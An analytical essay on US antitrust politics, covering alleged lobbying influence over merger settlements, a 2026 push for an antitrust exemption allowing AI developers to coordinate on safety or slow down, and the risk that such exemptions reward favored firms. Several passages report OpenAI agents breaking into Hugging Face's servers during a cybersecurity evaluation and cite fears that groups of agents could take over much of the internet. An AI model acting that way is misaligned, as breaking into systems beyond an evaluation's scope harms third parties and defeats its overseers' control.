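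A better defense of Woodward is that he dislikes merger lawsuits in general. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say he has described merger reviews largely as a tax on dealmaking. PYMNTS, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that he told staff it was more efficient to avoid drawn-out litigation. If Woodward would let almost any merger through, HPE may have wasted its money on lobbyists, and its settlement reflected a policy that one can criticize without alleging favoritism.

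Most of the evidence against this innocent explanation comes from anonymous sources. The Journal interviewed more than three dozen Department employees, lobbyists, lawyers and others. It reported that Mike Davis, one of HPE's lobbyists, pressed antitrust officials to approve his clients' deals and appealed to their superiors when they refused. Current and former officials said that some mergers now won approval or mild settlements because of political ties. Techdirt's *WSJ* (2026), a fiercely hostile commentary, quotes these findings and Davis's description of himself as "the best fixer in Washington". That boast is weaker evidence than it looks, since a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his influence to future clients.

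### Omnicom's advertising condition

In June 2025 the FTC let Omnicom buy Interpublic, a rival advertising group, for about $13.5 billion. The FTC's order bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints. Individual clients can still choose where to advertise.

The FTC's demands are documented in a public order, so they can be confirmed without anonymous sources. The FTC argued that with fewer large advertising agencies left, the remaining ones could coordinate more easily. That is an ordinary antitrust theory, and an agreement among competitors to boycott a publisher can be illegal. But the condition singles out one motive for coordination and matches a complaint by Trump's allies, notably Elon Musk's company X, that advertisers had conspired against them. By the time of the order, Trump had removed the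 FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

The Omnicom settlement looks more like policy than access, because the FTC stated its demand openly and the settlement can be explained without assuming that Omnicom obtained a favor. It also shows that this distinction is incomplete, because an administration can use a merger to serve its allies without giving the merging companies anything they want. Because FTC settlements fall outside the Tunney Act, no judge had to decide whether this one was in the public interest.

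### Compass–Anywhere and TransDigm–Stellant

Compass and Anywhere, two of the largest American real-estate brokerages, agreed to merge in 2025. The Department let the deal proceed without a second request, the detailed demand for documents that begins a full merger investigation. The agencies send second requests in only about 2 percent of reported mergers, so the absence of one is, alone, little evidence of political influence. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Calls For Congressional Investigation of Corruption at Bondi DOJ* repeats an accusation from The Wall Street Journal that Slater wanted an investigation and her superiors overruled her.

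A merger between two leading competitors is a natural candidate for a second request, so the report is plausible. But the Department filed no lawsuit, so the Tunney Act did not apply. Unlike in the HPE case, no one has testified publicly about what the companies asked for or what Slater's superiors told her.

TransDigm, an aerospace company, agreed in December 2025 to buy Stellant Systems for $960 million. Both companies make certain radar components for the Navy and Air Force. Sisco and Nylen's sources said that by July 2026 the Division's staff had prepared a lawsuit, but the Department's leaders had not approved it and were negotiating a settlement. Defense officials reportedly feared that the military would depend on a single supplier and pay much more for parts. The same sources said Woodward had rejected at least two other merger challenges. The Department replied that he supports merger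 enforcement, "including litigation, when appropriate".

If the sources are right, this case is a good test of the national-security argument. In the HPE case, the Department cited the intelligence agencies' support as a reason to settle. Here, the Defense Department's concerns favored a challenge, and the Antitrust Division agreed with them. A leader who gives weight to security agencies only when they favor a merger is not really deferring to their expertise. However, a settlement might still protect the military, for example by requiring TransDigm to sell a product line. The account also does not mention a well-connected lobbyist, so Woodward's reluctance to sue is, if anything, evidence for the innocent explanation that he opposes merger cases in general.

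### Live Nation and a pardon

In May 2024 the Department and a group of states sued Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster, and asked the court to break it up. The government had allowed Live Nation and Ticketmaster to merge in 2010 under a decree with behavioral remedies and had later accused Live Nation of violating it. The Department settled the new case in March 2026, about a month after Slater's removal, and Assefi oversaw the settlement.

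The settlement and its timing are matters of record. Critics allege that Live Nation's lobbying produced it, as the American Economic Liberties Project had suggested when Slater was removed. A new head of the Division might also have settled because he judged the risks of trial differently, and the sequence of events fits both explanations. The states that had sued alongside the Department had to accept the settlement's terms or continue without the Department's lawyers, and many continued. Techdirt complained that the settlement had left the states without support.

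In other testimony to the House, Alford raised a related criminal case. The Division had accused Tim Leiweke, an arena executive whose company did business with Live Nation, of rigging the bidding for a university arena in Texas. Trump pardoned him before trial. Trey Gowdy, a former Republican congressman, represented Leiweke. Alford could name only one other possible example of such a pardon, which Trump granted posthumously in 2019 to Zay Jeffries, another Gowdy client.

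Trump's pardon of Leiweke is harder to defend as policy than any of the merger decisions, because it did not benefit other defendants and Trump did not announce that bid rigging would go unpunished. Trump may have thought the charge unjust, and nobody has shown that he granted the pardon as a favor to Gowdy. But the Constitution does not require a president to give reasons for a pardon, so there is no procedure like the Tunney Act's for finding out why he granted it.

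### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

The largest of the disputed deals is Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion. The companies own competing film studios and television networks, including CBS and CNN. Primack reports that the Department cleared the deal without remedies.

In December 2025, when Netflix had agreed to buy much of Warner instead, Trump said that he would be involved in the government's decision and that CNN should be sold. Those remarks show that he wanted a say, but not that he ordered this clearance. Officials with Woodward's views might have granted it without his prompting.

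Twelve states challenged the Paramount-Warner Bros. merger in July 2026 (Harvard Law Today's *Will 12 states block the $111B Paramount-Warner Bros. merger?* (2026)). They had also challenged Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, a rival broadcaster. That challenge was part of a broader rise in state merger cases, which Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes. Woodward accused state attorneys general of "gamesmanship" and "antitrust overenforcement". He said states should be involved when a merger harms local markets, but "when it is national, we expect to lead".

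In September the Department also told the court that it supported Paramount's request that the states post a bond of $1.88 billion. A bond compensates the companies if a judge halts their merger and the plaintiffs then lose, which is a reasonable purpose because delay can be very expensive. But the federal government does not have to post a bond when it seeks such an order, and few states could risk a sum of that size. If judges routinely demanded such bonds, states would still have the right to challenge mergers that federal officials had cleared, but they could rarely afford to have one halted before it closed.

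By early October the states had settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. During the talks, The Wall Street Journal had reported a proposal for Paramount to invest $1.5 billion in California film and television production. Bloomberg had reported that Paramount might have to pay $30 million for each film it fell short of a promised 30 theatrical releases a year. The film promise has some connection to competition, since two merged studios may make fewer films.

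The California investment is much harder to justify on those grounds. It resembles the "Invest in America" plan that HPE offered the Justice Department, with benefits for one state's workers instead of relief for customers. State attorneys general are mostly elected and have their own careers to consider, so when they take over merger enforcement from federal appointees, a different set of politicians makes the decisions.

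### What researchers have measured

Individual cases cannot show how often connections change the result. Most mergers go through no matter who lobbies for them. A lobbyist with a good record may choose clients who would have won anyway, while a company with a weak case has more reason to hire a lobbyist. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of reviews.

*The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), by Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao, found that merging companies received more favorable antitrust reviews when they were based in the districts or states of powerful members of the congressional committees that oversee the antitrust agencies.

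Such companies might differ from others in ways that also make their mergers less harmful. The study therefore used events that changed a company's link to a politician for reasons plausibly unrelated to the merger. It also included a falsification test, which checks that no effect appears where the theory predicts none. These steps make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but a home district is an indirect measure of influence. A favorable review does not prove that a merger was harmful, and a politician may legitimately give an agency useful information about a local employer.

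Older studies of the FTC found a similar pattern, but they also suggest that politicians can push the agency toward suing. Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison reported in *Antitrust Pork Barrel* (1982) that the FTC was more likely to dismiss cases against companies from the districts of the members of Congress who oversaw it. Malcolm Coate, Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney used the agency's internal files in *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* (1990) and found that congressional hearings and press coverage made it more likely to challenge a merger.

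*The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (2022), by Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales, examines why enforcement has weakened since the 1960s. It finds no sign that voters demanded this. Regulators and judges brought it about, mostly without announcing any such intention at their confirmation hearings, and the paper identifies pressure from big business as a likely cause. Woodward could cite this as proof of his argument that unelected officials make policy without a mandate. But many of those regulators were political appointees like him, so the paper gives little support to his view that appointees carry out what voters want.

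None of these studies tests Alford's allegation that lobbyists used personal friendships with the Department's leaders to get particular mergers cleared. To test it, researchers would need to know who contacted whom about each merger, but companies need not disclose their contacts when officials clear a merger without a lawsuit.

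## The campaign for an AI safety exemption, 2026

In 2026 AI developers and their allies sought an antitrust exemption for agreements among competing developers, a broader request than asking officials to leave a single merger alone. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in July. In September the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the leading developers to slow down together. Within a week, consumers had sued four of them, alleging that they had agreed to do so. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

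### Sharing warnings and slowing down

The campaign combined two requests that raise very different antitrust problems. Developers want to warn one another about threats, and some also want to agree to develop or release their models more slowly.

The usual example of a threat is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model, cheaply copying much of its ability. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary of the July bill by Senator Adam Schiff's office. If Anthropic shared the account details and network addresses, OpenAI and Google could look for the same customers.

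Consumers lose little from such an exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, concedes that some of it is presumably legal already but argues that company lawyers block it anyway because the law is unclear. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole said members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

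An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without hearing the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a judge agreed to weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

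Felstead also points out that any serious pause needs firm commitments, a way to check on competitors and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause after a failed safety test, the legal risk is small, but a competitor that carries on takes the lead. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

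The two requests do overlap. Suppose several American developers have comparable new models and want to delay distillation by releasing them only to trusted partners at first. A single open release would give Chinese labs something to copy, so the plan works only if they all hold back. Just Security uses this example to argue that an exemption must cover some delays as well as information sharing. It is a good argument for short delays with a specific purpose, but it does little to justify a general limit on the pace of AI development.

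### What the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the House version, H.R. 9914. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the announcement from Schiff's office, lists Google and several AI safety groups as endorsers, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In it, the sponsors spoke mostly about China, Google's representative spoke about threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks, and nobody quoted argued for slowing AI development.

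The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, goes further and defines six "covered" risks. One is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran will steal, distill or weaponize American AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. Another is that AI will substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The bill also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes. The last is vulnerability to intruders who could cause such harm or who work for one of the four countries. Job losses are not covered, so developers could not use the exemption to slow down for the sake of workers.

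Section 3 lets competitors exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill does allow other purposes if they make up no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

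The bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Schiff's office described this as delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models, but the text covers much more than deployment and is not limited to high-risk models. Evaluations can themselves be dangerous, so a right to limit them is less odd in a safety bill than it looks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

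Before they start a joint delay, the companies must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General for antitrust, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The Department does not have to approve the plan or reply, and the companies do not have to wait. The newspaper exemption, by contrast, takes effect only with the Attorney General's written consent. According to the one-page summary, companies must give notice "before any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, not for exchanges of information.

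The exemption is an affirmative defense, and a company would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both are more likely than not. Exclusive purpose would be hard to prove for a joint delay, because a delay that protects the public may also give a company with a late product time to catch up. Relying on an affirmative defense also weakens the bill's promise of certainty. Felstead worries that a developer's chief lawyer will advise against a pause to avoid years of litigation, and the defense would improve the developer's chance of winning in court without ensuring that it avoids a lawsuit.

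The bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct outside the exemption, but the protection within it is broad. The bill uses the definition of "antitrust laws" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones, as well as the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. The exemption would therefore limit what the FTC can do, although companies would not have to notify the agency.

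Under a separate clause, the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. This clause applies only to sharing information and assistance. The drafters may have left out joint delays because a delay can itself resemble a boycott or a division of the market. Companies still could not fix prices under the provision on joint delays, since a price agreement is not a way of delaying AI for security reasons. But the summary lists these offenses as things that "stay illegal" without mentioning that the clause does not cover joint delays.

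The ban on boycotts also complicates the sponsors' main example. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share a list of suspicious accounts and each decides alone whom to ban, they are probably safe. If they agree to refuse the same customers, a court might call that a boycott. They could perhaps present the agreement as a joint limit on the "use" of AI, but they would have to notify the Department first.

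The bill exempts the notices from freedom-of-information requests, gives officials no discretion to release them, and lets the Department use them only for the injunction power in section 4. Companies have a fair reason to want secrecy, since a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. But the secrecy covers the whole notice, so it would also hide an agreement from the customers and competitors it affects.

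Under section 4, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. In such a case, the exemption does not protect the companies if they fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground means a court could end a sincere but counterproductive pause, such as one that let a less careful developer take the lead. Private plaintiffs and states could not use this ground, because it applies only in the Attorney General's cases.

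### The defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. Latta tried this in June 2026 with an early version of the exemption, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The amendment gave federal officials more control than the July bill does. Companies would have had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC of a planned delay, and either could have sought an injunction. Either could also have ended the exemption by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith or were otherwise behaving unreasonably. Under the July bill, a judge decides whether the companies have met the test, which reduces the Attorney General's power to withdraw protection from a company he dislikes. But the bill also drops the requirement to notify the FTC, which leaves the Antitrust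 Division as the only agency that knows about every joint delay.

Supporters got further in the Senate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation before negotiations earlier in the year. The exemption appears to have been dropped afterwards, and it is unclear whether the final bill will contain one.

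### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's answer

The push for a slowdown became a public campaign over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

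On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went from asking for tools to asking for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had become much better at building its own successors since roughly that summer, and that the Hugging Face incident showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal recklessly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

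Amodei's plan had three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed itself to, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

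He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the legitimate core of the case for an exemption, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. But antitrust law is supposed to stop competitors from protecting themselves this way, since any agreement not to outdo one another removes the risk of falling behind.

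Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, also responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

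OpenAI's position can be consistent with Amodei's. Existing law lets the companies discuss security threats and safety tests, and they can continue while Congress decides whether to permit more. But if they had already agreed on how fast to develop their models, they had done what Amodei thought they needed permission to do. Lehane's confirmation that they were working together does not establish whether they had made such an agreement.

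### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI developer, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs use AI in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and they hope to represent other subscribers.

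As Stan describes it, the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It claims that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, Altman's response as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

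That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often ask for legal protection when the law is uncertain, and a company that asks for permission to make one kind of agreement has not admitted making it. The plaintiffs' argument about the sequence of statements is stronger, since competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than merely expressed similar opinions. They will also need evidence that the slowdown happened and harmed subscribers, but Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast".

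The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This position was probably partly tactical, because it leaves the companies less room for the Noerr-Pennington defense that the automakers could have used in 2019.

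According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), no judge had certified the case as a class action by October 3. No court appears to have ruled on whether an agreement existed. Even if Congress had passed the Schiff–Banks bill in July, it might not have helped the defendants much. The bill could have protected their exchanges of security information, but any agreement to slow down would have needed written notice to the Antitrust Division beforehand.

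### The administration's response

President Trump was unsympathetic to the fears behind the campaign. On September 14, the day Altman answered Amodei, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A president who doubts the danger has little reason to relax antitrust law because of it, though Trump's remark was not about antitrust law.

The administration nonetheless made safety agreements with the same companies. Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for outside evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include all the companies in the *Buist*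 case.

The accord is not an antitrust exemption. If the companies hire auditors because the White House asked each of them to, a plaintiff would struggle to show that they conspired, and auditing does not reduce what they sell. But if they used meetings about the accord to agree on slower releases, the President's signature would be a doubtful defense. The accord is more than the tacit approval that the Supreme Court found insufficient in 1940, but Congress did not enact it.

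In October the administration attacked the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business jargon, is whatever keeps competitors from threatening a successful company. The article reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption so that they could slow development together. Amodei's public request was for a narrow waiver, and the companies may have asked for more in private.

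The charge has some force, because a joint slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf, who accepted that Amodei's concern might be sincere, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown would keep the leaders ahead if every serious competitor had to join, but smaller developers and foreign labs would catch up if they kept going.

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design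 of its models.

The FTC began this inquiry in the summer, before Amodei's essay, and it concerns consumer protection rather than antitrust. Nobody has shown that the FTC opened it to influence the exemption campaign, and the Hugging Face break-in gave the agency an obvious reason to ask about safety. Still, within a few weeks Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government for legal protection, making voluntary promises to the President and answering subpoenas, so they had a great deal to gain from officials' goodwill.

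### Exemption, guidance or regulation

The case for a narrow exemption is strongest for information sharing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A business review letter often takes months, which is too slow for a company that has just discovered an attack. The agencies have asked for public comment on issuing new guidelines, but guidelines would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

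Just Security compares this with cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies remained nervous, and Congress passed the 2015 exemption. It may have legalized little new conduct, but it made the law far clearer. This is a helpful precedent for sharing warnings about distillation, but it offers much less support for a joint slowdown, because sharing information about cyber threats does not normally involve an agreement to sell less.

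Other lawyers think existing law allows more cooperation than the campaign implies. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several ways developers can work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead wants any new federal guidelines to explain when judges might weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. Such guidelines would help, but they would not bind judges, so a company considering an expensive pause might reasonably want a statute.

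Critics on the other side do not want private companies to set the pace at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Some senators preferred to legislate. In mid-September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

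Public regulation is a better way to achieve a general slowdown than an antitrust exemption. Developers would hardly need an exemption if a statute required them to stop at a certain level of danger, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. A statute would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and it would let elected legislators decide how much progress to give up for safety. The main objection is that a good law might arrive too late if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months. A narrow exemption for temporary delays could be useful until the law passes.

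By November Amodei himself was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic had already adopted some measures on its own, including a 14-day version of the speed limit. A company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to restrain itself, and it would need little protection for following a law that also bound its competitors.

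Trump remained opposed. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The Schiff–Banks bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

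## How an exemption power could reward favored firms

Congress has not given any official the power to exempt AI safety agreements, so nobody could have traded such an exemption for a favor yet. Whether anyone could do so later depends on how Congress writes the law, especially on what the law lets an official withhold, because a company has no reason to offer favors for protection it already has by law.

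### From application to revocation

If Congress required certification, as it did for newspapers in 1970, and limited certificates to "trusted" American developers, officials would have to decide which developers counted as trusted. They could ask an applicant to show good faith by signing a voluntary pledge or working with the military. A company could also offer these things unprompted, or hire lobbyists who know the officials.

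The Detroit newspapers waited more than two years for a decision, but an AI developer applying for an exemption to delay a dangerous release may not be able to wait two months. An official could therefore pressure the company without refusing its application, by asking for more documents until it offered a concession, such as dropping a lawsuit against the government. A quick decision can also be a favor. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people said that the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve Nvidia's sales faster. This doesn't prove favoritism, since he may have thought his staff were too slow.

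An official has the most room to bargain when he can attach conditions to an exemption. Some conditions would concern safety, such as outside audits, but he could also ask for a factory in a particular state, a payment to the Treasury, or a change in how a model answers political questions. HPE, for example, offered more than $70 billion of American investment in an antitrust case about wireless networks. Such offers are usually not bribes, because the official receives nothing personally, and he can defend them in public as a good deal for the country.

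The official might also decide which companies a certificate covers. If the companies share warnings about attacks, a developer that is left out learns of threats later. It might offer the official concessions to get in, and its competitors might do the same to keep it out. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all startups are already outside the Frontier Model Forum, where the largest developers share such information. But in a joint delay, an outsider can keep selling while the others wait, so the participants would want the official to insist that their competitor join.

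Finally, if a certificate expires, an official could ask for new concessions at each renewal, and if he can revoke it at will, he could ask at any time. The company could also offer not to criticize him or challenge his other decisions. It may hold back without being asked, as the Miami Herald did when it stopped running cartoons of Edwin Meese while he considered the Detroit application.

### What an exemption is worth

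A hypothetical developer wants to join an agreement to delay new models, and its lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance of losing an antitrust suit over $2 billion in harm to customers. Treble damages would be $6 billion, so the expected loss is $600 million. An exemption that removed the whole risk would be worth that much to the company.

That is the most it would pay to avoid these damages, but it could also avoid them by staying out of the agreement. If joining were worth only $200 million, it would pay no more than that for permission. In other ways the figure is too low, because it omits legal fees and because each participant in an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for the damages the whole group caused.

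Frequent renewal gives officials more chances to bargain. Suppose the agreement lasts four years and each year's protection is worth $150 million. An official who certifies it for the full term bargains once, over $600 million, and then has nothing left to withhold. If each certificate lasts a year, he bargains four times, over $150 million each time. The total is the same, but he can now respond to what the company has said or done since the last renewal, and a new administration can reopen the terms. Short certificates also have a legitimate purpose, because the danger that justified a delay may pass.

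If an official can exclude a competitor from the certificate, the official can take offers from both the developer and the competitor. Suppose the certificate covers shared warnings, and that exclusion would cost one competitor $300 million and bring the developer $100 million in new business. The certificate would then be worth $700 million to the developer if the competitor is excluded, and the competitor would pay up to $300 million to be included.

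### Tariff exemptions and political donations

Tariff exemptions provide the best statistical evidence that officials use such powers selectively. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing new tariffs on Chinese goods, and importers could apply to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) for exemptions. USTR was supposed to consider whether a tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether buyers could find the product outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. Exemptions lasted a year and could be renewed.

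*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which USTR approved 14.6 percent. It compares the decisions with each company's lobbying and with donations by its political action committee, which collects money from employees and other affiliates. It uses figures from the 2016 election cycle because companies had not yet foreseen the tariffs and so could not have donated to escape them.

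The analysis controlled for the product, the industry, the company's size and finances, and USTR's stated criteria. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, and the same increase in donations to Democrats with a 3.40 point lower chance. The same increase in lobbying was associated with a 2.15 point higher chance. An approval added about $51 million to the market value of the median company.

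The penalty for Democratic donors is the most telling result. If political spending only helped companies explain their problems to officials, donations to Democrats should not have hurt them. The researchers infer a quid pro quo, but the donations they used were made in 2016, before anyone expected the tariffs, so companies could not have made them in exchange for exemptions. The results are more consistent with an administration that rewarded its friends than with one that sold exemptions.

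The overall effect was modest. Fotak and his colleagues estimate that without the influence of political spending, USTR would have granted 928 exemptions instead of 1,022. They could not observe private relationships, and they studied only one administration. One of their control variables, whether a product was on a list of goods strategically important to China, is also doubtful. They say USTR virtually never approved listed products, but their summary figures show that these made up 62 percent of approved applications and 35 percent of rejected ones. The link with donations still appears when they leave this variable out.

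As a check, they examined 14,671 requests for exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department handled these under an inspector general's oversight, and the public could comment on each request. Donations and lobbying had no measurable effect on the decisions. The scrutiny may explain the difference, but the Commerce Department also approved almost 89 percent of these requests, and an official who approves nearly every request has less to offer in return for support. The USTR process was much more opaque. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quotes a review that found USTR "did not fully document its procedures for internal decision-making".

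A Cato Institute brief concluded that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from using tariff exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents. The study cannot be used to predict what a particular official would do with an AI exemption, but it suggests that published criteria alone would not keep politics out of the decision.

### The price of Nvidia's export licenses

No one has documented a bargain behind the tariff decisions, but Nvidia bargained openly for permission to sell AI chips in China. In April 2025 the administration stopped it from selling its H20 chip there. By August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese chip sales in return for export licenses, according to an unnamed source in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Later that month Nvidia's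 finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent.

A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers how he and Trump had arrived at that figure. Trump asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted, according to a transcript quoted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). On $10 billion of sales, the difference between 50 and 25 percent is $2.5 billion.

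Congress had tried to prevent such charges by forbidding, in the export-control statute, any fee "in connection with" a license application. The administration instead collects the 25 percent as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but a new rule requires a U.S. laboratory to test them before they go to China, and the tariff is due when they enter the United States. Most or all chips for American use are exempt.

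The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether the arrangement complies with either the export-control or the tariff statute. It also describes the arrangement's constitutionality as uncertain, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Supporters can reply that the tariff might apply to some chips meant for American use and would not apply to chips made in the United States.

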